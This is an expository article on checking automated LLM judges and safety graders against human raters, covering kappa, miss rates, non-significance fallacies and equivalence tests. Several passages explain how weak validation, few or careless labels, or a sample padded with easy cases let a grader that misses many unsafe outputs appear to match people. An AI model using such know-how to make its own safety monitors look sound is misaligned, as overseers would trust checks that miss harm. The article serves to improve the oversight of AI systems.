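# Showing that an automated judge agrees with human raters

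## Automated judges and the usual ways of comparing them with people

An automated judge is a language model or classifier that scores or labels the outputs of an AI system in place of a person. Researchers use automated judges because they are faster and cheaper than human raters, and mostly call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note that the term usually means language models evaluating other language models, but they extend it to any labelling of texts or images that people used to do. A safety grader is an automated judge that decides whether an output or action is harmful or breaks a rule.

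Much of what anyone knows about the safety of AI systems comes from such graders. In a benchmark, a grader reads thousands of answers and turns them into one number, such as the share that are harmful. Developers look at these scores when deciding whether to release a model, and after release they can run graders on live conversations to block an output or flag it for a person. Graders also shape training data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on how to order a model's training examples, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini both cleaned the training set and produced every harmful-response rate in the results.

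The use of automated judges has grown faster than the practice of checking them. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Over the whole period, 679 papers used a judge, but only 254 of them (37%) explicitly compared it with human judgments. Validation is not much better in medicine. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 validated the judge without any human expert, and another 21 used one to four experts.

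### The usual validation

When researchers do validate a judge, people and the judge label the same sample of outputs, and the paper reports how well their labels match. The human label on each item is the reference label. For *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that look up documents before they answer, two annotators labelled 100 examples. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, matched one annotator on 96% of the examples and the other on 95%.

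Some papers also measure how often human raters agree with one another. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators labelled 30 responses each. The judge's labels matched theirs in 86.7% of the 180 comparisons, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. The paper concludes from these similar rates that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with one another.

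*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists nine measures of agreement in common use. In the 13 studies that reported a plain agreement rate with experts, the rate ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc. It reports that researchers typically calculate an agreement measure and use it to justify replacing human ratings, with no formal basis for the design of the study.

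### One table and the figures it yields

Suppose people read 100 chatbot responses and call 20 of them unsafe. An automated safety grader reads the same 100 and flags 14 of the 20 unsafe responses and 1 of the 80 safe ones.

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Grader: safe | 6 | 79 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of responses on which the two verdicts match: 14 + 79 = 93 out of 100, or 93%.

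A well-known weakness of percentage agreement is that two raters who both say "safe" most of the time will often match even if neither reads anything. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching text, gives the example of 94 schoolchildren who answered a question about smoking once on paper and once in an interview. Their answers matched 91.5% of the time, but some would have matched even if the two sets of answers were unrelated.

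Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader's 15 flags were assigned to responses at random. People call 20% of responses unsafe and the grader calls 15% unsafe, so both would say "unsafe" on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of responses and "safe" on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. Chance agreement is the sum, 71%, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

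Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and when some raters skipped items, and on a numerical scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. It adds little when there are two raters and no missing labels, and here it is also 0.76.

None of this measures the miss rate (also called the false-negative rate), which is the share of truly unsafe cases that the judge passes as safe. The grader passed 6 of 20, so its miss rate is 30%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of truly safe cases that the judge flags. The grader flagged 1 of 80, so its false-alarm rate is 1.25%.

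A reader who sees only "93% agreement, kappa 0.76" is unlikely to guess that nearly a third of the unsafe responses got through. Safe responses make up four fifths of the sample, and the grader's excellent record on them swamps its poor record on the rest. A grader that passed everything would still reach 80% agreement. Kappa would expose that one, with a value of exactly 0, but kappa too blends misses and false alarms into a single number. Compare the grader with a second, more suspicious one that catches 18 of the 20 unsafe responses at the price of 7 false alarms. (F1, in the table, is another popular summary. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags.)

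| | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 93% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.25% | 8.75% |

Anyone choosing by agreement or kappa would pick the first grader by a small margin and get three times as many misses. That might be the right choice if false alarms did great harm and misses did little. But agreement and kappa don't measure the harm from each kind of error, so it has to be estimated separately.

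Real validations can look much like this invented one. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, people labelled 200 responses and called 112 of them unsafe. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 93%, and 13 of its 14 errors were misses. Its miss rate of 12% depends on the makeup of the sample, which the researchers built from 100 responses that the grader flagged and 100 that it passed. Among these, 99 flagged responses and 13 passed ones were unsafe. If the grader flagged 100 of 1,000 responses, and the same proportions of flagged and passed responses were unsafe, it would catch 99 unsafe responses and miss 117. Its miss rate would then be 54%, and the true share of harmful responses would be close to 22%, not the 10% it flagged. The paper calls its harmful-response rates "mild under-estimates". They may be, since a well-trained model's passed responses are probably safer than those in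 the sample, but 93% agreement isn't enough to establish that. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) shows the same pattern with another grader, which matched the human harmful-or-not label in about 94% of 5,000 decisions but missed 76 of the 146 harmful ones.

### Tests, power and intervals

Researchers often also test whether the judge and the human raters differ. Such a test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. In the example, the null hypothesis is that the grader and the people have the same underlying tendency to flag a response, and that the people flagged 20 and the grader 15 by chance. The standard test for paired verdicts (McNemar's test, here in its exact form) uses only the 7 disagreements, because the 93 responses on which the grader and the people agree contribute nothing to that gap. Under the null hypothesis, each disagreement is equally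 likely to be a miss or a false alarm. The actual split was 6 misses to 1 false alarm.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. Seven fair coin tosses split 6 to 1 or 7 to 0, in either direction, in 16 of the 128 possible sequences, so p = 0.125. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. This result isn't, so a paper about this grader could truthfully report that it found no significant difference from human raters.

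*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings of these numbers. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A large p-value means only that the data would not be unusual under the null hypothesis, and the same data may fit many other hypotheses too. The calculation makes many other assumptions, including that nobody chose the analysis for its result. A team that tries ten prompts for its judge and reports only the one that best matches the human labels violates that assumption.

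Power is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. For the usual test, the positive conclusion is that a difference exists, and researchers have to specify the size of that difference before they can calculate power. Suppose one response in five is unsafe, and the grader misses 30% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1.25% of safe ones. On a random sample of 100 responses, the coin-toss test detects the difference only about one time in three, well below the 80% power that researchers commonly plan for.

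A confidence interval gives a range of values instead of a yes-or-no result. Roughly, a 95% interval contains every value that the data would not reject at the 0.05 level. Over many valid uses of the method, 95% of such intervals contain the true value, but any one interval either contains it or does not. For the grader's agreement rate, 93 out of 100, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%. For its miss rate, 6 out of 20, it runs from about 12% to 54%. The second interval is so wide because only the 20 unsafe responses in the validation sample of 100 provide information about misses.

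Readers seem to handle confidence intervals better than p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a 2026 review of studies on how people interpret statistics, found that people who see an interval are less likely to say flatly that an effect is present or absent. Many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

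### Why "substantial" is not an answer

Kappa usually comes with an adjective. *EUDAIMONIA* calls its 0.71 "substantial". So does *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) for the 0.75 of its best judge, a Gemini model that checks replies to users who show signs of psychosis. (Across that study's seven criteria and three judges, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.)

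Adjectives such as "substantial" for levels of agreement go back to Landis and Koch (1977). *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* labels kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was.

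Other scales draw the lines elsewhere. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians read blood-flow scans, applies two scales, and on the stricter one a kappa between 0.60 and 0.79 is only "moderate". The statistician Joseph Fleiss called anything above 0.75 "excellent". Social scientists who use alpha commonly want 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions. The example grader's 0.76 is therefore excellent, substantial, moderate, or good enough for tentative conclusions, depending on the standard. The sample is also too small to establish the grader's band on Landis and Koch's scale, since the 95% interval for its kappa runs from about 0.59 to 0.93 and touches three of their bands. A paper can also claim strong agreement when its kappa falls in a low band. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for mental-health conversations, reports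 kappas of 0.33 to 0.39 for its judge and notes that they count as "fair", but describes the judge's alignment with the annotators as strong.

The stricter scale comes from McHugh, whose 2012 guide to kappa for medical laboratories describes a case much like that of an automated judge. An automated reader of biological samples agreed with human readers on 94.2% of samples, with a kappa of 0.555. McHugh asks how a laboratory director could tell from these two figures whether patients were getting correct results, and concludes that kappa does not provide enough information.

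F1 is no better. It does ignore the easy cases that both raters call safe, but the two graders above both have an F1 of 0.80, despite miss rates of 30% and 10%. Calderon and colleagues ask, "Is an F1 score of 0.6 sufficient?" They find no established criterion for deciding, and their own test for replacing human annotators is meant to fill that gap. Accepting a safety grader would require a stated limit on the miss rate and enough unsafe examples in the sample to show that the grader stays within it.

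## Why a non-significant difference does not show agreement

Researchers who defend an automated judge with a non-significant test are relying on an argument that they seldom write out in full:

1. The study tested whether the judge's verdicts differ from the human raters' verdicts.
2. The difference was not statistically significant.
3. If the judge differed from the raters by enough to matter, the test would have come out significant.
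4. Therefore the judge does not differ from the raters by enough to matter.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but step 3, a claim about power, is often false. It is false for the example grader, which misses 30% of unsafe responses. With a random sample of 100 responses, McNemar's test would detect a significant difference between this grader and people only about one time in three, so about two in three such studies would report no significant difference.

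A non-significant result here is only very weak evidence that a grader's errors are balanced. A grader that also makes 7 errors per 100 responses, but with as many false alarms as misses, would get a non-significant result about 98% of the time. The example grader, whose errors are lopsided, gets one about 68% of the time. The result is less than one and a half times as likely for the balanced grader, so a reader who was unsure which of the two was being tested should be nearly as unsure afterwards.

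Medical statisticians have warned about step 3 for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared a drug with an injection procedure for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. A test at the 0.05 level comes out significant about that often when there is no difference, so the result was almost no evidence of whether the treatments differed by that much. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

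The same mistake can hide a real benefit. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five found a significant effect, yet the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland attribute the long delay in recognising the benefit of streptokinase, the main drug, to the non-significant trials.

The warnings have had limited effect. About half of research papers and conference presentations contain the misreading, according to the University of Oxford's announcement of *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026), a *PNAS* paper with the same warning.

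### Weaker studies pass more easily

Suppose the team labels 1,000 responses instead of 100, and every count in the example grows tenfold. The table compares that validation with the original and two others.

| Validation | Misses | False alarms | Miss rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example grader, 100 responses | 6 | 1 | 30% | 0.125 |
| Example grader, 1,000 responses | 60 | 10 | 30% | below 0.000000001 |
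| Grader that passes everything, 25 responses (5 unsafe) | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.0625 |
| Much better grader, 10,000 responses (2,000 unsafe) | 100 | 50 | 5% | below 0.0001 |

The example grader is no worse on 1,000 responses than on 100. The larger sample narrows the 95% interval for its miss rate from 12–54% to about 24–37%, and the team now finds a significant difference.

The grader in the third row doesn't read the responses, yet it "does not differ significantly from human raters". Five disagreements can never produce a significant result at the usual 5% level, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. A validation with no labelled responses would also find no significant difference. The best grader in the table does differ significantly from human raters. It flags 19.5% of responses where people flag 20%, a gap that few users would care about, but 10,000 labels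 are enough to detect it.

Careless labelling also helps a judge pass the test. If annotators added ten mistaken labels to the original 100, creating five extra misses and five extra false alarms, the split would go from 6–1 to 11–6 and the p-value would rise from 0.125 to 0.33. A developer who wants to report parity with human raters therefore has a reason to collect few labels and not worry much about their quality. Most developers surely don't reason this way, but the test doesn't discourage it.

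Two graders that both agree closely with human raters can't be very far from each other, but two graders can each show no significant difference from the raters and still differ significantly from each other. The grader from the previous section with 2 misses and 7 false alarms doesn't differ significantly from the raters (p = 0.18), and neither does the example grader. But the example grader flags 15 of the 100 responses and the other grader flags 25. However their errors overlap, McNemar's test finds a significant difference between the two graders, with a p-value between 0.002 and 0.021.

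With more data, the example grader's difference from the human raters would become significant, because its errors are mostly misses. More data would not help with a grader whose errors cancel, such as one with 600 misses and 600 false alarms, which gets a p-value of 1. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found many such cancelling errors in a neighbouring field, where developers claim that a language model performs as well after they compress it to make it cheaper to run. In one comparison, two compressed versions of a model took the same 1,000 mathematics problems and scored 0.58 percentage points apart, but 9.1% of the answers were right only in the first version and 8.5% only in the second. In a larger collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 pairs had identical scores, and in 128 of those pairs the models got different questions right.

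### Adding a power calculation

Step 3 is a claim about power, so a researcher who gets a non-significant result might check it by calculating the test's power, and accept "no difference" only if the power was high. The calculation requires a value for the true difference, and researchers often use the difference that the study has just observed. Statisticians call power calculated this way "observed power".

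Observed power can't show that a non-significant difference means agreement, because the p-value already determines observed power. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows this for a simple one-sided test. In that test, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%, and larger p-values correspond to less, so a non-significant result can never have high observed power. For the example grader, the observed power of about one in three adds little to the p-value of 0.125.

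Observed power also misleads when researchers compare studies. Of two non-significant studies, the one with higher observed power has the smaller p-value, and so more evidence of a difference, but researchers who rely on observed power would take it as the better support for no difference. Hoenig and Heisey found articles recommending some form of after-the-fact power calculation in 19 applied journals, and at least two journals had a policy of asking authors for one.

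This objection does not apply to every power calculation that researchers make after a study. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) defends some of them, and criticizes researchers for accepting calculations made beforehand without question. A calculation adds information that the p-value lacks if it uses a difference chosen independently of the study's results, such as the smallest one that would harm a patient. This is a much better approach, and drug regulators tried it for a long time.

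In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule for checking that a copy of a drug reaches the bloodstream to much the same extent as the original. According to a history of such studies by BEBAC, a consultancy that specialises in them, a copy passed if the study found no significant difference at the 0.05 level and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference of 20%. People called this the 80/20 rule, or the power approach. No other country's regulator adopted it.

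The power requirement did some good. In BEBAC's worked example, 12 volunteers take both versions, and the copy's average is within 4% of the original's. The difference is not significant, so the study would pass if that were enough, but it fails because its estimated power is only 46.4%.

The flaw appears when studies become more precise. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, considers a case in which a true difference of up to 20 units in either direction is acceptable. The study has 10 degrees of freedom (which reflect how much data went into estimating the noise), about what 12 volunteers provide. Suppose two such studies both observe a difference of 10 units, but the first has a standard error of 6 and the second has a standard error of 2. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the observed difference,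 so the second study is more precise.

| | Standard error 6 | Standard error 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | 10 | 10 |
| Difference ÷ standard error | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Significant (ratio above 2.23)? | No | Yes |
| Estimated power at least 80% (standard error at most 6.44)? | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict of the power approach | Equivalent | Not equivalent |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.9 to 20.9 | 6.4 to 13.6 |

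The power approach passes the study whose interval extends past the limit of 20 but fails the one whose interval is well within it. As the standard error approaches zero, the observed difference must also approach zero for the product to pass. Schuirmann, who worked at the FDA, called this "an illogical property for the procedure to have".

Hoenig and Heisey call the power approach "logically doomed" and illustrate the problem with an example. A study estimates an effect of 2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result is just short of significance. The interval includes 4, so the data do not rule out an effect that large. Someone using the power approach would rule it out, because a study of this precision would have had a 97% chance of a significant result if the true effect were 4. But that 97% is calculated without using the study's actual estimate of 2.

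Schuirmann also calculated how often the power approach would approve a product whose true difference lies exactly at the limit. The rate depends on the study's precision and size. With 10 degrees of freedom it peaks at 0.060, with 40 at 0.096, and with 100 at about 0.119. The peak approaches 0.20 as the degrees of freedom increase further. Many users had believed that the rate was 5%, because they ran the test at the 0.05 level, and others that it was 20%, because they required 80% power.

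For studies more precise than those at the peak, the rate falls almost to zero, but these studies also reject good products. With 40 degrees of freedom and a standard error one eighth the size of the limit, a product identical to the original passes 95% of the time, while one that differs by 60% of the limit, which is still acceptable, almost never passes. The procedure Schuirmann preferred, two one-sided tests (TOST), keeps the rate of wrong approvals at or below whatever level the user chooses, and extra precision never makes a good product less likely to pass. According to *Bioequivalence*, a short history of the field, the FDA's 1992 guidance settled on a rule of this type, which requires the 90% confidence interval to fall inside fixed limits.

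Someone validating a judge can easily reinvent the power approach by writing, for example, "the study had 80% power to detect a 10-point difference, and found no significant difference". Samples of human labels often number in the hundreds, where the upper end of Schuirmann's range applies, so a judge that is 10 points off could pass nearly one time in five. With several thousand labels, the same test would start to fail judges that are only a point or two off.

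### Making the data rule out a difference

Both versions of the argument presume that there is no difference unless the data show one. Hoenig and Heisey recommend reversing the burden of proof by presuming a difference large enough to matter and concluding otherwise only if the data rule it out. A small or careless study then makes agreement harder to show. This approach requires someone to state an equivalence margin, the largest difference in either direction that they will accept as unimportant, before seeing the data.

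Developers of language models rarely set a numerical margin in advance when they claim that two systems are equivalent. Singh audited such claims about compressed models in research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation, and none of the 16 eligible claims came with such a margin. The sample is small and concerns compression, not judging, but the claims have the same form as "our judge performs like a human rater".

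Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, ran both kinds of test on the same human ratings. They wanted to show that automated judges change their scores in response to features that have nothing to do with quality, such as an answer's length or tone, so they had a language model rewrite answers without altering the content. If the rewriting had also made the answers worse, a judge would have been right to mark them down. To show bias, they therefore also had to show that quality had stayed the same.

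Six graduate students compared 500 rewritten answers with the originals, with three students rating each pair on a five-point scale where 3 meant equally good. They rated factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality, separately for changes of length and changes of tone. This gave eight averages, all between 2.94 and 3.02. Xu and colleagues first tested whether each average differed from 3 and found no significant difference (the smallest p-value was 0.086). They pointed out that the lack of a significant difference was not itself evidence of equivalence, and then applied an equivalence test, TOST, with a margin of 0.30 points fixed in advance. All eight averages passed, with p-values below 10⁻⁸.

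The conclusion about the overall quality of answers with altered length depended heavily on the choice of test. Their average rating was 2.94 over 250 pairs. With about 330 pairs and the same average and spread of ratings, the difference from 3 would have been significant, and a researcher using the usual test would have had to report that the rewriting damaged the answers. The equivalence test would have passed by a wider margin than it did with 250 pairs.

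The paper defends the 0.30 margin on the grounds that it is less than a tenth of the scale. This is a weak defence, but it hardly matters here because all eight averages would also have passed at half that margin. A more serious limit is that the test applies only to averages. In 6.3% of the individual ratings of overall quality, the students marked the answer with altered length as worse than the original.

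An equivalence test can also fail without showing that a difference exists, and researchers then have to report that they don't know whether the two methods agree. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* (ICML 2026) argues for equivalence tests throughout the evaluation of language models and rejects "we observed no effect" as a method of showing that two ways of measuring agree. Its benchmark compared three pairs of measurement set-ups on 198 difficult science questions, to test whether the accuracy of a model's stated confidence stayed the same within a small margin. All three comparisons were inconclusive. In two of them the confidence interval included zero, so the usual test would have found no significant difference, and less careful researchers could have reported this as agreement.

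The third interval excluded zero, but that comparison was also inconclusive. The data showed evidence of a difference but couldn't establish whether it exceeded the margin. With a large enough sample, significance stops being informative, because even an effect far too small to matter can be significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen. Instead of significance, it reports how tightly the data bound the effect.

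*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats its null results similarly, reporting the smallest margin at which each would have passed an equivalence test. In one replication, with a sample of 33, the estimated effect was 0.08 standard deviations and far from significant. The smallest passing margin was 0.43 standard deviations, too wide to defend as unimportant, so the paper classes the result as inconclusive. It does not use margins calculated this way to claim equivalence for any of its results. These margins show which differences the data exclude, but even a very poor study will pass at a margin widened to fit its results.

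## How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test builds the reversed burden of proof into its hypotheses. Write $D$ for the true difference between the share of responses that the judge flags and the share that people flag, and $\delta$ for the equivalence margin. The null hypothesis $H_0$ and the alternative $H_1$ are

$$H_0:\ D \le -\delta \ \text{ or } \ D \ge \delta \qquad\qquad H_1:\ -\delta < D < \delta$$

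Because of this reversal, the 5% level in an equivalence test limits the chance of declaring agreement when the difference is unacceptable, whereas in the usual test it limits the chance of declaring a difference that does not exist. Senn (2001), in *Statistical issues in bioequivalance*, credits Westlake with making this argument about copies of drugs, where the error regulators most need to control is wrongly declaring equivalence.

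The margin has to be larger than zero, because only an infinite sample could show that two rates are exactly equal (*Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials).

### Two tests, and both must reject

The null hypothesis covers two regions, "too low" and "too high", and TOST tests each of them separately. If $d$ is the observed difference and $SE$ its standard error, the two test statistics are

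$$T_1 = \frac{d + \delta}{SE} \qquad\qquad T_2 = \frac{\delta - d}{SE}$$

$T_1$ counts how many standard errors the observed difference lies above the lower limit, and $T_2$ counts how many it lies below the upper limit. In a large sample, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when its statistic is at least 1.645. Small samples of measurements need a somewhat higher threshold, from Student's t distribution. The judge passes only if both tests reject.

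The example grader flagged 15 of 100 responses and people flagged 20, so $d$ is −5 percentage points. For paired verdicts with $b$ misses and $c$ false alarms among $n$ responses, the standard error is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

With 6 misses and 1 false alarm in 100 responses, that comes to 2.6 points.

| | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ (not too low) | 0 | 1.92 |
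| $T_2$ (not too high) | 3.85 | 5.77 |
| Both at least 1.645? | No | Yes |

The grader fails at a margin of 5 and passes at 10. $T_2$ is easily large enough to pass in both columns, since nothing in the data suggests that this grader flags too much. The grader must pass both tests, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two, which is 0.027 at a margin of 10.

TOST runs two tests but doesn't need the usual correction for multiple tests, which makes each one stricter because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. A grader can't flag both 10 points too few and 10 points too many, so if it is outside the margin, only one of the two null hypotheses is true. To pass that grader, the study has to reject the true one by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other test can only make a wrong pass less likely. The general rule appears in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s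 “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), an exchange about bioequivalence. Each test can use the full 5% if the claim requires every test to reject, but has to use less if a single rejection is enough to support the claim.

Few people calculate $T_1$ and $T_2$, because a confidence interval gives the same answer. $T_1 \ge 1.645$ rearranges to $d - 1.645\,SE \ge -\delta$, and $T_2 \ge 1.645$ rearranges to $d + 1.645\,SE \le \delta$. The left-hand sides are the ends of the ordinary 90% confidence interval for the difference, so both tests reject exactly when the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. For the example grader, the interval runs from −9.3 to −0.7, which is within a margin of 10 but not a margin of 5.

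### Why some regulators want a 95% interval

A 90% interval corresponds to a 5% risk of a wrong pass, because it leaves out 5% at each end and the true difference can lie beyond only one end.

European regulators allow half that risk in clinical trials. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency expects a 95% interval to lie within the margin, which limits the risk of wrongly concluding equivalence to 2.5%. This matches the standard for trials that try to show a new drug is better, which conventionally use a two-sided test at the 5% level and so have a 2.5% risk of declaring a drug better when it is merely equal. Otherwise, a company could get a more lenient error rate by trying to show that its drug is "no worse" instead of "better". In its guidance on statistical principles for clinical trials, the FDA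 also prefers setting one-sided tests at half the usual two-sided level, for consistency with the 95% intervals that researchers generally report.

The European guideline does not cover bioequivalence studies, which use a 90% interval. Senn recounts that Kirkwood proposed the ordinary 95% interval for these studies, while Schuirmann proposed running each one-sided test at 5%, which corresponds to the 90% interval. By 2001 Schuirmann's version was the internationally agreed approach. The choice between the two levels is a decision about how often to accept a product that should fail, and has no mathematical basis.

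The choice of level changes the result for the example grader. Its 95% interval runs from −10.1 to 0.1, so at a margin of 10 the grader passes under the rule for copies of drugs but just fails under the rule for clinical trials. A team that fixes the margin in advance but not the level can therefore try the other rule if its grader fails the first.

### Different and equivalent at once

The usual test checks whether the difference could be zero, while the equivalence test checks whether it could be as large as the margin. Either test can succeed or fail regardless of the other's result. The example grader produces all four combinations of results, depending on the margin and on whether the team labelled 100 responses or 1,000. With 1,000 responses and every count ten times larger, the standard error falls to 0.8 points and the 90% interval narrows to about −6.4 to −3.6.

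| | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 responses | No significant difference, equivalence not shown | No significant difference, equivalent |
| 1,000 responses | Significant difference, equivalence not shown | Significant difference, equivalent |

(The 90% interval for 100 responses excludes zero, but a two-sided test at the 0.05 level corresponds to the 95% interval, which includes it.)

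The results in the bottom right cell are consistent. The grader does flag fewer responses than people do, but the shortfall is smaller than the amount the team had decided to tolerate. In the bottom left cell, the interval includes −5, so the data show a difference but not whether it is larger than the margin. The top left cell is inconclusive.

Combinations like the one in the bottom right cell also cause problems in drug trials. In *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, Ganju and Rom (2017) object that a new drug can be declared superior when it is better by less than the margin, even though the old drug could be called non-inferior to the new one by the same margin. They propose distinguishing statistical superiority from clinical superiority. A developer who announces that one judge "significantly outperforms" another would have the same problem if the gap were smaller than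 the margin the developer uses to call a judge as good as people.

The pass in the top right cell is the least secure result in the table. The formula for the standard error is approximate and tends to underestimate it when there are few disagreements. In a sample of 100 responses, a grader exactly at the 10-point margin, with a true rate of 10 misses and no false alarms per 100 responses, would pass about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A more careful method recalculates the standard error assuming the true gap is 10 points. It gives the example grader a p-value of about 0.06 instead of 0.027, so the grader fails. With 1,000 responses, both methods give the same verdict.

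Reversing the burden of proof also means that careless labeling no longer helps a grader pass. In the usual test, ten careless labels, split evenly between extra misses and extra false alarms, made the example grader's difference from people look less significant. In the equivalence test, the same labels widen the 90% interval to between −11.7 and 1.7, so the grader fails at a margin of 10.

Other kinds of carelessness still make the test easier to pass. The FDA's guidance warns that many flaws in the design or conduct of an equivalence trial push the result towards equivalence. Suppose the team adds 900 obviously harmless responses to the original 100, and the grader and the people call all of them safe. The 6 misses and 1 false alarm are now spread over 1,000 responses, so the difference shrinks to half a percentage point and the 90% interval runs from −0.9 to −0.1. The grader passes at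 a margin of 1 point, even though it still misses 30% of the unsafe responses. TOST can guarantee a limit on random error in the difference the team chose to measure, but it doesn't protect against choosing the wrong difference or a sample that is too easy.

### When only one direction matters

A judge can fail an equivalence test by being better than human raters. Suppose a panel of experts decides the correct verdict on 500 cases, and ordinary raters match the panel on 80% of them while the judge matches it on 90%. Only the judge is right in 75 cases, and only the raters in 25. The 90% interval for the judge's advantage runs from 6.8 to 13.2 points. That is entirely above a margin of 5 points, so the judge is not equivalent to the raters, and more data would only make this clearer.

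A non-inferiority test drops the upper limit. Where a higher score is better, its hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ D \le -\delta \qquad\qquad H_1:\ D > -\delta$$

A non-inferiority test uses $T_1$ alone, which is equivalent to checking that the lower end of the interval is above $-\delta$. The judge in the example passes easily, because 6.8 is well above −5. Penn State's course notes *Statistical Inference* present TOST as a non-inferiority test and a "non-superiority" test, both of which must reject their null hypotheses.

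A test of a copied drug needs both a lower and an upper limit, because too little of the drug may not work and too much may be harmful. Even two products from the same company can differ in potency. In a trial cited by Senn, two dry powder versions of the asthma drug formoterol differed fourfold in potency, which surprised the trial's designers.

Whether to test a judge for equivalence or non-inferiority depends on the measure. Non-inferiority suits accuracy against an independent standard, because higher accuracy is not a problem. It is a poor fit for the share of responses flagged, because a judge can flag too many as well as too few. A team worried about misses might require only that the judge flag at most 10 percentage points fewer responses than people do, but a judge that flags everything would meet that requirement. Non-inferiority also has little meaning when the human labels are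 themselves the standard. The judge can then at best tie with the raters, because the analysis counts every departure from their labels as an error, even when the judge is right and they are wrong.

*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, notes that the one-sided test needs less data. This gives researchers a reason to choose it even when differences in either direction matter, so they should choose both the test and the margin before they collect labels.

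### How many cases it takes

If the judge and the raters truly have the same rate, the number of cases needed for an equivalence test is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2\, \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the level of each one-sided test, and $\beta$ is the accepted probability that an equivalent judge fails (one minus the power). Each $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with the probability given in the subscript. For a level of 5% and power of 80%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_{\beta/2}$ is 1.282. The formula halves $\beta$ because, even when the true difference is zero, the estimated difference can by chance be too high or too low to pass.

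Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the people's verdict on a single case. When each verdict is either safe or unsafe, and the judge and the people have the same true rate of unsafe verdicts, $\sigma^2$ equals the share of cases on which they disagree. If they disagree on 7% of cases, a margin of 5 points requires $(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.07 / 0.05^2$, or about 240 cases, and a margin of 2 points requires about 1,500. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases, and doubling the rate of disagreement doubles it.

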